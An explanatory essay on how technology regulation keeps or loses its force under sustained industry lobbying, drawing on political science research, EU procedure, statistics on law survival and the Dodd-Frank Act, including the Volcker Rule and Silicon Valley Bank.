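# What determines whether technology regulation survives sustained industry lobbying

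## How a regulation can lose its force without being repealed

Technology regulation consists of the binding rules that governments place on technical products and services, from medical implants to social networks and artificial intelligence. Companies that have to follow these rules lobby legislators and officials, directly or through trade associations, to shape them. After a law passes, companies can keep lobbying for years for a later start date, a narrower scope or lighter enforcement. Some rules keep their force through this, while others lose most of it. A rule is durable to the extent that its text, start date, scope and enforcement stay intact in the years after it passes.

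Repeal, the most visible way for a rule to end, ought to be rare, because a bill that changes a law usually has to clear the same hurdles as the bill that made it. The American politics scholars Patashnik and Zelizer argue in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) that this does not make a law safe. Opponents who lack the votes for repeal can deny a programme the money it needs, or pass later laws that leave the earlier one without practical effect. Patashnik calls the second tactic smothering. Kelman explains in *How to sustain reforms* that the law stays on the books while new policies destroy its spirit. Hollowing out is a broader term for any such loss of practical force in a law that formally survives.

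### What can give way

Suppose that in 2030 a legislature passes a law on internet-connected home security cameras. From January 2032, each of the forty companies that sell them must have an independent laboratory test every new model for security flaws. An inspectorate with fifty staff enforces the law and can fine companies that break it.

A law on the security of home cameras can stay on the statute book but do almost nothing after a series of changes. First, an amendment replaces the laboratory test with a duty to "assess" each model and lets companies check their own cameras. Then the start date moves from 2032 to 2034. People in Brussels often call such a delay "stopping the clock". It keeps every duty in place for later, but it rewards the companies that had put off preparing and leaves two more years to lobby for other changes. The legislature then exempts companies with fewer than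 500 employees, which excludes thirty-one of the forty sellers. Supporters of a change like this usually call it simplification, meaning an amendment that cuts compliance costs by narrowing who has to comply or what they must do. Finally, a budget cut leaves the inspectorate with four staff, who open no cases.

Lost enforcement is the hardest of these to see from outside, since the wording of the duty need not change. The Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, included a duty to have health insurance. In 2017 Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero but left the duty in the statute. Amendments leave a clearer record, but counting them can mislead because some make a law stronger. In 1939 Congress moved the first Social Security pensions forward from 1942 to 1940 and made them more generous. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, the young programme was less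 popular than a rival form of old-age assistance that already paid out, and the changes helped to save it.

### Why lobbying outlasts the vote

Suppose laboratory testing costs each of the forty camera companies $3 million a year, or $120 million in all, and safer cameras are worth $20 a year to each of ten million households, or $200 million in all, so the law does more good than harm. But each company would save $3 million a year by getting rid of the test, enough to pay for several lobbyists, while hardly any household would give up a day's work to defend $20.

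The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group whose members each stand to gain a little will struggle to organise, because everyone enjoys the result whether or not they helped achieve it. The political scientist Melnick applies this to clean air, arguing that lawmaking driven by interest-group politics will systematically neglect the many people who each want slightly cleaner air, while the costs of environmental rules fall heavily on fairly few companies.

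The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. He used the term client politics for policies that benefit a few while many bear the costs, such as public works on rivers and harbours, an example in Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*. Much technology regulation benefits many while a few bear the costs, which Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. Someone, often a politician or a campaigner, has to rouse the public for long enough to get a law passed. Patashnik and Zelizer write that public interest tends to wane afterwards, just as the groups that lost are gathering their resources for the next fight.

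Voters could correct this in elections but mostly do not, for reasons the Chicago economist Stigler explained in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). A traveller chooses between train and plane on each trip, and the market adds up those choices. Asking the whole electorate to vote on every such question would be far too expensive, so voters give representatives wide discretion to decide and seldom learn the outcome of any one decision.

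Hye Young You (2014), in *Three Essays on Lobbying*, examined more than 630,000 American lobbying reports from 1998 to 2012 and found that almost half of the lobbying on specific bills took place after Congress had passed them. Many statutes set only a vague framework and leave an agency to fill in the details, and companies lobby over those details. Some of these companies had left the lobbying before passage to larger firms or trade associations, which paid for it. You's figure covers companies seeking benefits as well as those trying to escape burdens, so it is weak evidence of how much of that lobbying weakens a law.

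### Five explanations of survival

Stigler would have expected few costly rules to survive such persistent lobbying. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit. Others later called this regulatory capture, in which a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it is meant to regulate. Stigler's best-known evidence was the weight limits that states set for trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. Across the 48 states, he found looser limits for four-wheel trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railways ran longer hauls on which trucks were no threat, and where the roads were better. Together these three factors accounted for half of the variation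 in the limits.

That pattern is weak evidence of capture. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay the alternative explanation that thinly populated states have long rail hauls and also less to fear from heavy trucks on the road, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. They add that Stigler's theory fits poorly with the environmental and consumer rules that Congress imposed against industry's opposition, and with the deregulation of airlines and trucking in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Wilson thought capture theory was misguided, and in the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test it, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, an online guide to the resulting book. A later version by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which the regulator weighs the support of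 consumers against that of industry and gives neither side everything, is easier to defend. Capture theory predicts that rules which burden a well-organised industry will weaken steadily, whoever governs, and that rules which shelter established firms will last. Stigler's example of shelter was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let in one new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

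Congress abolished that board after deregulating the airlines in 1978, and this became a standard case for a rival explanation, policy feedback. Policy feedback is the effect of a law on later politics through the groups, investments and habits it creates. In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) describes how a policy gives people resources and incentives and shapes how they understand their own interests. For instance, pensions for American Civil War veterans gave them a reason to organise, and they then demanded better pensions.

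In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik applied the idea to reforms that serve the general public against the wishes of organised interests. He found that the reforms that last break up the interests that had formed around the old policy. Airline deregulation abolished the agency that had defended the old system. Competition then bankrupted carriers that had depended on regulation, while new airlines appeared and the industry invested in routes that suited an open market. Eventually, few companies had both the motive and the means to bring the old rules back. By contrast, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left Congress's procedures for passing tax bills unchanged, and the loopholes returned.

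A 1990s reform of government purchasing had mixed results, in Patashnik's assessment. It brought in new suppliers with a stake in the change, but the old interest groups survived, and members of Congress still had an incentive to concentrate on scandals. Steve Kelman, who helped lead the reform from inside the government, found it hard to disagree with any of Patashnik's assessment.

Feedback theory predicts that a rule will last once companies have spent money on complying and somebody earns a living from it, as the laboratories do in the camera example. It also predicts that rules are more vulnerable when their benefits arrive late or in small portions. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that the direct beneficiaries of such rules seldom form an effective lobby, because each has too little at stake. Feedback can also strengthen a rule's opponents. Pierson cites David Vogel's history of American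 business in the 1970s, when new regulations affected many industries at once. Executives who had never thought of themselves as allies discovered a common interest and founded or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. Scholars have tended to study cases in which feedback appeared, so they know more about what it can do than about when it will happen.

Legislators can also try to protect a rule from their successors. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that a coalition in power expects to lose office one day and therefore writes protections into the law, such as fixed terms for officials, independence from the president, or wording specific enough to leave little discretion. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, points to a gap in this argument, since the new majority that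 the protections guard against can rewrite the law that contains them.

Lewis argues that an agency the president cannot steer tends to produce policy close to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to abolish it. Using data on all the US administrative agencies that Congress and presidents set up between 1946 and 1997, Lewis found that those insulated from presidential control lasted longer. This is good evidence about agencies but weaker evidence about rules, because an agency can survive after the rules it enforces have lost their force. Patashnik and Zelizer also note that a law's opponents often get some of their preferred structures into it even when they lose. Insulation theory predicts that rules with an independent enforcer, a high voting threshold for changes or a private right of action (which lets individuals sue a company without waiting for a regulator)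 will outlast rules that rest on an ordinary statute and a ministry's budget.

None of these accounts gives much weight to public and political attention. *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper 2010), the closing chapter of a book on the rules of corporate control in Europe and Japan, treats it as central: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience is how much attention the public and politicians pay to an issue at a given time. When an issue gets little attention, officials defer to those with expertise, mostly companies, and decisions move to committees that include managers or their appointees.

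In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) accepts that the public can follow only a few issues at once, and reviews evidence that business does not always lose when an issue draws wide public attention. Swiss companies lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but they stayed united against a proposed inheritance tax, argued that it would kill small and medium-sized firms, and helped to turn opinion against it. British banks divided after the financial crisis. Once harsh reform looked certain, each fought for its own exemptions, and the government could play them off against one another. If Culpepper is right, a rule should weaken when public attention is low and in technical settings, and should hold or tighten after a scandal.

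Perhaps the simplest explanation is that the people who passed the law lose power. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found, according to Patashnik and Zelizer, that American laws that met more opposition in the final vote were amended more in later years, and that laws passed during periods of one-party control were more likely to keep their original form. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that laws one party passes alone also run a higher risk of repeal, because parties are good at mobilising opposition and may stay angry until they return to office. If this explanation is right, laws should be weakened most often in the years after a change of majority.

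Some cases don't fit this view well. The Republicans kept the White House in 1988, yet George H. W. Bush, who had been vice-president when the tax reform passed, still pushed for new corporate tax breaks. That same year, Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act by a wide margin to help the elderly pay for prescription drugs. It repealed the act about a year later, after opponents had spread the false claim that every pensioner would pay the top premium of $800. A change of majority is also hard to separate from fading attention, because the scandal behind a law is often several years old by the time a new government takes office.

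### How the European Union makes and changes a law

In the European Union, these pressures work through a procedure with several stages. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal, normally with an impact assessment that compares the likely effects of several options. In most fields, only the Commission can propose a law. The draft goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Each works out its own position. Negotiators for both then meet with the Commission behind closed doors, in meetings called trilogues, until they agree on a single text. Parliament and the Council must both approve that text, which in the Council usually requires at least 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

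An EU law generally enters into force within weeks of publication, but most of its duties may not apply until years later. During that gap, companies can see what the law will cost them, while the public has not yet felt any benefit. If the law is a directive, all 27 member states must also write it into national law, and companies can lobby each of them.

An amendment goes through the same process, which protects a law because a company has to persuade the Commission to propose the change and then win a majority in both the Parliament and the Council. The protection weakens once the Commission proposes a change, since members of the Parliament and governments can then add their own demands. The Commission can also combine amendments to several laws in one omnibus bill, as it has done for simplification since 2025. Journalists and campaign groups that could closely follow changes to one contested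 law may struggle to follow changes to five in the same bill.

Much of what a company must do in practice is set outside the law itself. EU product laws tend to state requirements in general terms, for example that a machine must be safe or that a device must resist tampering. The Commission then asks European standards organisations, which are private bodies, to write harmonised standards with the technical detail. Committees of experts draft these standards, and many of the experts work for the companies that will use them. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may prove compliance another way, but it must then make its own case and bear the risk of being wrong.

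For riskier products, the law may also require an outside check before sale by a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has approved and reported to the Commission. The notified body examines the product or the maker's quality controls and issues a certificate. Where the law requires a certificate, the company cannot legally sell the product without one.

Standards and notified bodies turn a general duty into something an engineer can carry out, but a law can stall at either. If the committees finish the standards late, companies can say with some justification that nobody has told them how to comply. If there are too few notified bodies, safe products have to wait to be assessed. Both problems are strong arguments for delaying the law, and companies have some influence over how fast the committees work. Culpepper describes a similar setting, with technical questions,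 expert committees and very little press coverage.

### Telling lobbying from honest correction

A rule can last without being good. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, kept new trunk airlines out of the market for four decades. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that laws aimed at one technology are especially likely to outlive their usefulness. In Dickinson's account, legislators write these laws in a moment of alarm, the largest companies shape them, and the technology then changes. Updating the rules has become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid it. He would rather leave most new technology to the general law of fraud, contract and negligence, which courts adapt case by case. But that law mostly acts after someone has suffered harm and can show who caused it, which is a serious limit where the harm is large or hard to trace. His warning about outdated rules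 holds even if one rejects his remedy.

Some changes that weaken a regulation therefore also repair it. Suppose the camera companies ask for their two-year delay because the country has only three qualified laboratories. The case for the delay is stronger if the inspectorate and the consumer groups also want it. A request from industry proves little by itself, since companies are often the first to find out that a rule does not work. The fact that they would gain from the change does not settle the matter either. Carrigan and Coglianese criticise Stigler for assuming that private and public interests conflict, when one measure can serve both.

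An outsider can check the claim that three laboratories can test only 200 device models a year when 900 are on sale. A consultant's forecast of lost jobs is much harder to check if the method is unpublished. An impact assessment shows whether officials tried to check such claims and whether they considered other remedies, such as approving more laboratories or starting with the cameras that people put in children's bedrooms. Governments sometimes skip the assessment because a deadline is close. The urgency may be real, but without the assessment nobody can tell whether a smaller change would have been enough.

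The clearest sign that a change has weakened a rule is that it abandons the rule's aim. If there are too few laboratories to test cameras independently, delaying the rule until enough have opened still leads to independent tests. An amendment that lets manufacturers assess their own cameras also solves the shortage, but it removes the independent tests.

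## How long laws last and what lobbying changes after they pass

People who study government long assumed that its agencies, once created, hardly ever end. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing the American federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Of the 175 agencies in 1923, 27 had ended by 1973, which is about 15%, or roughly 0.3% a year. This method understates how often agencies ended, because an agency that Congress created in 1930 and abolished in 1950 appears at neither date.

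*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) avoided this problem by following 2,059 federal programmes year by year from 1971 to 2003. A programme is a line of federal spending with its own purpose, such as a grant scheme, and one agency may run many. In each year of its first decade, a programme had a 4 to 5% chance of being restructured or ended. The chance of being ended was about 1% a year, roughly three times the rate in Kaufman's figures for agencies, although programmes are smaller and easier to end.

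A law's hazard rate is the chance that the legislature will change or end it in a given year, having left it alone until then. If the hazard rate *h* stays constant, the share of laws still unchanged after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. At 4.5% a year, 0.955^20 is about 0.40, so about 60% of programmes would be changed or ended within twenty years.

| Years | Share changed or ended at least once, at 4.5% a year | Average number of changes per programme, at 4.5% a year | Share ended, at 1% a year |
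|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 0.23 | 5% |
| 10 | 37% | 0.45 | 10% |
| 20 | 60% | 0.90 | 18% |

Berry, Burden and Howell nevertheless write that one should expect every programme to change. That is true of the average number of changes, which reaches one per programme after about 22 years. But some programmes will have changed two or three times by then, while about 36% would still have their original form.

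Even 60% in twenty years is probably too high. The calculation applies the first decade's rate to the second, but the risk may fall as programmes age. It also assumes that every programme faces the same risk. If half of them faced a yearly risk of 8% and the other half a risk of 1%, the average would still be 4.5%, but only about 50% would change within twenty years, because many of the changes would be to programmes that had already changed.

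These rates are only a rough guide to how long regulation lasts. A spending programme has recipients who would miss the money, and rarely would an industry profit from its end, as the camera companies would from the end of testing. Budget records also show when a programme ends, because its spending stops. A researcher who tracks only the text of a regulation would count it as still in force even if nobody enforced it.

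### When legislators reopen a law

Programmes in the same data were at greater risk when the party that had enacted them lost seats in Congress. This supports the simplest explanation of why laws weaken, which is that the people who passed them lose power. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) found a similar pattern over a much longer period. They counted 89 major laws that Congress repealed between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. Repeals rose sharply when the majority party was united and had returned to power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did after the 1994 election.

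LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* reports a survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Repeal became more likely once voters removed the coalition behind a law and opinion in Congress shifted left or right. It became less likely as the House and the Senate moved further apart, presumably because each could block the other. Attempts at repeal are much more common than successes. Congress held more than fifty votes on repealing the Affordable Care Act between 2013 and 2016, and the act survived them all.

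The short-lived Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act is an exception to this pattern. Econlib's *the 1989 repeal of an entitlement* notes that the case does not meet all of Ragusa's conditions for a successful repeal. A model based on party majorities would not account for a revolt among a law's own beneficiaries.

The factors that predict amendment differ somewhat from those that predict repeal. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that significant American laws were less stable if they were passed under divided government or by a House and Senate that disagreed strongly. Later political conditions and court decisions also affected the laws' stability.

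Disagreement between the House and the Senate therefore seems to have opposite effects depending on when it occurs. If the chambers disagree when a law passes, the law is a compromise, and some of those who wanted more may try to change it later. If the disagreement develops afterward, it makes existing laws harder to change. The safest law would be one passed when the chambers agreed and followed by a period when they didn't. Patashnik's warning that laws passed by one party alone run a higher risk of repeal can also be true, since Maltzman and Shipan studied all amendments, including those that strengthen a law.

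Court rulings last much longer than spending programmes. *The Hazards of Precedent*, a survival study of about 50,000 opinions that the Illinois Supreme Court issued between 1819 and 2005, found that 721 had ceased to be good law. It estimates that an opinion has about a 1% chance of ever being overruled, which is roughly the chance that a federal programme will end in a single year. Judges may be more reluctant than legislators to undo earlier decisions, but many opinions also settle disputes that nobody else has any reason to reopen.

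### Policies that last because nobody returns to them

Survival rates alone cannot show whether passing a law makes a lasting difference, because a popular enough policy might have become law a few years later anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied this problem in *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (zdgroff, 2023), using the history of more than 800 policies on which American states had held close referendums since 1900.

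Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, keeping only the referendums that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%. A proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote is much like one that wins 49.5%, and bad weather or a late advertisement might have reversed either result. If narrow winners are much more likely than narrow losers to be in force decades later, the vote itself is the most plausible cause.

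A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. The gap starts at 100 percentage points and shrinks fastest in the first few decades, mainly because supporters of many defeated policies tried again and won. After that, it hardly changes. Freitas-Groff estimates that half the effect of a vote is gone after about fifty years, and that passing a policy probably adds at least a hundred years to the time it is in force. The second estimate extrapolates well beyond the period the data cover.

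About a fifth of the winning policies were gone after a century. If they had disappeared at an even pace, the hazard rate would be about 0.2% a year, far below the 1% for federal spending programmes. However, some of the policies in force after a century may have lapsed and returned in between.

Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) used the same design in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* to study second attempts at passing local referendums on land preservation. Places where a proposal had just failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than places where one had just passed, and to approve about 0.28 more, so more than half of the additional attempts succeeded. The places that tried again showed no systematic change of strategy, so persistence alone seems to have achieved a good deal. Companies that lose a vote on a regulation can also keep trying, and they can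 usually afford to do so for longer than a local conservation group.

Freitas-Groff found that a policy's importance made no difference to whether it survived, whether importance was measured by a score or by official forecasts of the policy's effect on public finances. Persistence was also similar across subjects and for policies of the left and the right, and it appeared again in smaller samples of state laws, acts of Congress and referendums outside the United States. In the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), Freitas-Groff concludes that many policies are in force, or not, for reasons unrelated to what voters currently want.

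Policies were less persistent if they attracted a lot of notice or left more room for bargaining, and technology regulation often resembles both kinds. The vote had a smaller lasting effect where a policy directly affected more people or where newspapers had covered the issue heavily before the election season. Taxes leave more room for bargaining than casino laws do, because a state either allows casinos or bans them but can set a tax at almost any level. People who lose a vote on a tax can therefore come back with a smaller demand. Freitas-Groff found signs of this for taxes and in Congress, where proposals that had failed often passed later in a weaker form.

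A duty to test home cameras is closer to a tax than to a casino ban because it can be adjusted by degree. A legislature can postpone it by one year or by four, and can exempt companies with fewer than 50 employees or fewer than 500. When a reader asked about American federal regulation, Freitas-Groff guessed that the overall pattern would be similar but that a weaker version of a rule would more often win in the end. This was a guess because the data contain too few cases in any one field, such as pollution control, to show whether that field is different.

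The results also bear on policy feedback, the idea that a law changes later politics by creating groups and investments that depend on it. The economists Coate and Morris argue in *Policy Persistence* that a policy encourages its beneficiaries to take actions that make them willing to pay more to keep it. For example, a farmer who buys land because of a crop subsidy will fight harder for the subsidy afterwards. Freitas-Groff looked for such effects and found no evidence that policies build their own support or that people change their minds once a policy is in place. The explanation that best fits the data is fading attention. A referendum takes place when interest in an issue is unusually high, and afterwards the people who might have reopened it turn to other matters.

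Feedback is therefore a poor general explanation of why policies last. A thirty-year-old rule may have no group that would defend it. But the finding does not refute Patashnik's narrower claim about reforms that organised interests keep attacking. Most policies in the referendum data probably had no such opponents, and an average over 800 of them could hide several dozen in which feedback decided the outcome.

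In the referendum data, a policy tends to stay as it is once the issue drops out of the news, which seems to conflict with Culpepper's argument that business gets its way when the public is not watching. The difference probably depends on who stops paying attention. Supporters and opponents of a state's school funding measure both move on after the vote, but after a vote on camera testing, forty companies still receive a bill from the laboratory every year, long after journalists and households have moved on. The very low hazard rates for policies in general therefore probably overstate how long a rule will last when its opponents are rich and permanent.

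### How much companies lobby after a law passes

American lobbying records confirm that many companies still follow a law after it passes. In one comparison, 76,641 entries in lobbying reports were matched to 174 contested laws that Congress passed between 2001 and 2010. The reports give only the period in which lobbying took place, so lobbying in the same quarter as the final vote could have come before or after it. Without these unclear cases, 43.6% of the lobbying came after the vote. Counting them all as lobbying before the vote lowers the share to 37.3%.

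Clients also paid about as much for this later work. When You divided the spending in each report by the number of issues it covered, the average was about $51,000 per issue after the vote and $50,000 before it. Some lobbyists were still working on laws that Congress had passed more than twenty months earlier.

The share of lobbying that came after passage ranged from 17% for the laws of 2001 and 2002 to 49% for those of 2009 and 2010. Part of the difference may come from a 2007 reform that made lobbyists report every quarter instead of twice a year, which made it easier to see what came after a vote. The share was larger for bills from the committees on energy and commerce and on taxation than for homeland security bills, which left fewer benefits to distribute later. Companies with a large market share lobbied both before and after passage. Companies that lobbied after passage relied more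 on their own staff and less on hired firms, and they approached agencies more often.

These figures, from You's 2017 journal article, measure lobbying effort but not its results. A company may lobby for years and get nothing, or get what the agency would have given it anyway.

### What the lobbying achieves

Evidence on the results of lobbying is much thinner. *Informational Lobbying*, a review of the research, rates it considerably worse than the evidence in other areas of social science. The review starts from the economist Gordon Tullock's question of why there is so little money in politics when governments have so much to give. If lobbying reliably bought favourable rules, companies ought to spend far more on it than they do. Total spending on federal lobbying was $3.3 billion in 2012, across all industries and causes, while Americans spent nearly half a trillion dollars on new vehicles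 alone in 2019.

One answer is that most lobbying fails because most attempts to change policy fail. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60% of them. The side with more money did not win much more often. The side defending existing policy had a large advantage because it could win by stopping a proposal at any one stage, while its opponents had to get through every stage.

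Passing a regulation should therefore shift the advantage to its supporters. Before the vote, the camera companies can win by blocking the bill in a single committee. Afterwards, they have to pass a bill of their own, which the supporters of testing can block. This helps explain why so many laws keep their text for decades despite steady lobbying. But supporters have this advantage only when a change needs its own bill. An agency can write a lenient rule or open fewer investigations without a vote in Congress, and Congress can cut the agency's budget with one line in a spending bill that has to pass anyway. Lobbying after passage is likely to achieve most on decisions that need the fewest people to agree.

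When an American agency turns a law into detailed rules, it normally publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone, and has to consider them before it issues the final version. This process leaves good records, so researchers can compare the draft, the comments and the final rule.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than thirty federal rules from 1994 to 2001, which had drawn almost 1,700 comments, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, and they found no similar response to other groups. This is the most direct evidence that lobbying can weaken a law after it passes. However, the sample is small, and the data can't be used to distinguish agencies that gave in to pressure from those that fixed real mistakes companies had pointed out, such as an impossible deadline.

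Other studies disagree about how far agencies give way. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that early research found little sign of disproportionate business influence, while later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, with more data, did find it. Computer analyses of large numbers of comments have found at best a weak link between what commenters ask for and what the final rules contain. Alexander Love looked at the places where agencies cited a comment in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of those places, the binding text had not changed. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from wealthy groups, and Love argues that they did so to protect the rule in court.

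Love's result suggests that a company's name in an official document is not proof of its influence. Companies may still have had considerable influence, because the remaining third of the citations came with changes, and a single change to a definition can decide whether a company has to comply at all.

Tran and colleagues wanted to test for a form of capture in which companies overwhelm a regulator with technical information that nobody else can match. They gathered 13,698 comments that American agencies received on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about artificial intelligence. After removing very short submissions, mass mailings and files without usable text, they had 2,664 left. They used language models to extract every source the commenters cited.

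They found little support for it in these comments. Business submitted the most comments, 709, but cited less in them than most other organisations did. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from business. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. Individuals were the only group that cited less than business.

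Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies they represent, and government documents more than twice as often. Companies may be leaving the legal argument to their associations while they describe their own experience. That would fit You's finding that trade associations carry much of the shared burden of lobbying before a law passes.

A count of citations misses some of what makes a comment persuasive. A company can report how long a safety test takes on its own systems without citing anything, and the regulator may have no other source for that figure. Tran and colleagues describe a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, in the press and before Congress, where they have a large advantage over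 other groups. Many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a regulation, so for those, Tran and colleagues had no final text in which to look for the comments' effect.

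## The Dodd-Frank Act and American banks since 2010

In July 2010, less than two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the broadest reform of American financial regulation since the Great Depression. The act put large banks under stricter supervision, moved much derivatives trading onto exchanges, created a consumer protection agency and restricted banks' trading with their own money. Congress has since weakened parts of the act, but regulators and presidential appointees have weakened it more.

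Congress left regulators to complete much of the Dodd-Frank Act. *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec, 2013) cites a count of 148 provisions that required agencies to write rules and another 182 that allowed them to. Regulators knew more than legislators about derivatives and bank capital, and they could adjust a rule later without a new act. Vague wording also let members of Congress who disagreed about a detail vote for the same bill.

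Agencies wrote the rules slowly. By July 2013, they had missed 172 of the 279 deadlines that had passed, according to the *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013) by Davis Polk, a corporate law firm. Three years later, they had finished 274 of the 390 rules on the firm's list and had not proposed 80, according to its *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016). (The firm's total is well above 148, probably because one provision can require several rules.) Republicans, nearly all of whom had voted against the act, won the House in November 2010. Some warned regulators to use restraint, and the agencies that oversee securities and derivatives had to fight for the money to do the extra work.

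### The Volcker Rule

Paul Volcker, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, wanted to stop banks from proprietary trading, or betting on market prices with their own money. The Volcker Rule bans it and limits banks' stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds. Senior officials in the Obama administration had thought the idea unnecessary and unworkable. They accepted it in 2010 to win over critics who found the Dodd-Frank bill too soft on banks.

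A bank's bets are hard to distinguish from its services to customers. A bank that makes a market in bonds buys them from one customer and holds them until another wants them. If the price rises while it holds them, the bank profits just as it would from a bet. The act permitted market making and left five agencies to define its limits.

The agencies logged their meetings on the Volcker rule from the start, at a stage when such contacts usually stay private. Krawiec counted about 450 meetings in the fifteen months before the agencies published a draft in October 2011. Banks and other financial companies accounted for 351 of them, and their law firms and trade associations for 67 more. Unions, campaign groups, the rule's two Senate sponsors and Volcker had 31 in total, barely more than JPMorgan Chase alone. Many meetings involved several organisations, and the count seems to include these once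 for each organisation present, so there were probably far fewer than 450 separate meetings.

A council of regulators received about 8,000 letters from the public in late 2010, and 91% were copies of one form letter that campaign groups had given their members. The 515 people who wrote their own letters averaged 86 words, while the securities industry's main trade association sent 19,500. Many of the 515 wanted bankers jailed, and hardly any suggested how to define market making.

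The pattern continued after the draft appeared. Krawiec and Liu, in *The Volcker Rule*, counted 947 further meetings, about 11% of them with public interest groups, and 18,450 letters, all but 381 of them form letters. The industry was also more united than one might expect. Although hedge funds competed with the banks' trading desks and could have welcomed the ban, they argued for a narrow reading of the rule because banks invested in their funds.

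What the banks gained from this effort is harder to establish. In 2012, while the agencies were still drafting the rule, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades it had described as hedging, and the final rule of December 2013 was stricter about hedging than the draft. One would predict this from Culpepper's account of public attention, but not from a count of meetings. The banks did gain time. The final rule came more than two years after Congress's deadline of October 2011, and the Federal Reserve later gave banks until July 2017 to give up some older fund investments. Volcker asked whether he was to understand that "lobbying is eternal" and that banks hoped the law itself would change by then.

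Congress changed the law in 2018 to exempt most banks with less than $10 billion in assets. The larger changes came from the agencies, by then under President Trump's appointees. The 2013 rule had presumed that a position held for less than 60 days was a bet unless the bank could show otherwise. In 2019 the agencies dropped that presumption and instead presumed that positions held for 60 days or more were not bets. They also presumed that a bank was making a market properly if it stayed within risk limits it had set itself. In 2020 they let banks invest in venture capital funds and some funds that make loans.

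The agencies argued that the old tests were so unclear that banks avoided legitimate trades, and that banks with little trading had to spend heavily to prove they were not speculating. This argument had some merit, since even regulators had struggled to apply the tests. The ban is still in the statute, but Martin Gruenberg, who voted against the 2019 changes on the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, objected that they exempted so many financial instruments that they effectively undid the ban.

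### The size threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

The industry's most persuasive complaint about Dodd-Frank concerned small banks. A bank with twenty employees has to read the same mortgage rule as a bank with 200,000, and it spreads the cost over far fewer loans. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found in a survey that compliance made up about 9% of running costs at banks with less than $100 million in assets, and about 3% at banks with between $1 billion and $10 billion. Those figures cover all banking regulation, and the number of small banks had been falling since the 1980s, so Dodd-Frank explains only part of the costs and the decline. Still, compliance takes up about three times as large a share of costs at the smallest banks, which gives them a reasonable case for an exemption.

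Congress responded in May 2018 with an act that passed the Senate by 67 votes to 31, with support from both parties. It simplified mortgage and capital rules for small banks. Banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets had automatically faced the strictest supervision, and the act raised that threshold to $250 billion. This supervision includes stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a crisis, and requirements to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a run. Raising the threshold did not help community banks, because none of them has $50 billion in assets.

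Regional banks argued that they took deposits and made loans like any small bank, and that none of them could bring down the financial system. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, agreed that the $50 billion threshold was too low, though he favoured a new figure well below $250 billion. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked the Senate in 2015 for a higher threshold.

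Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning.

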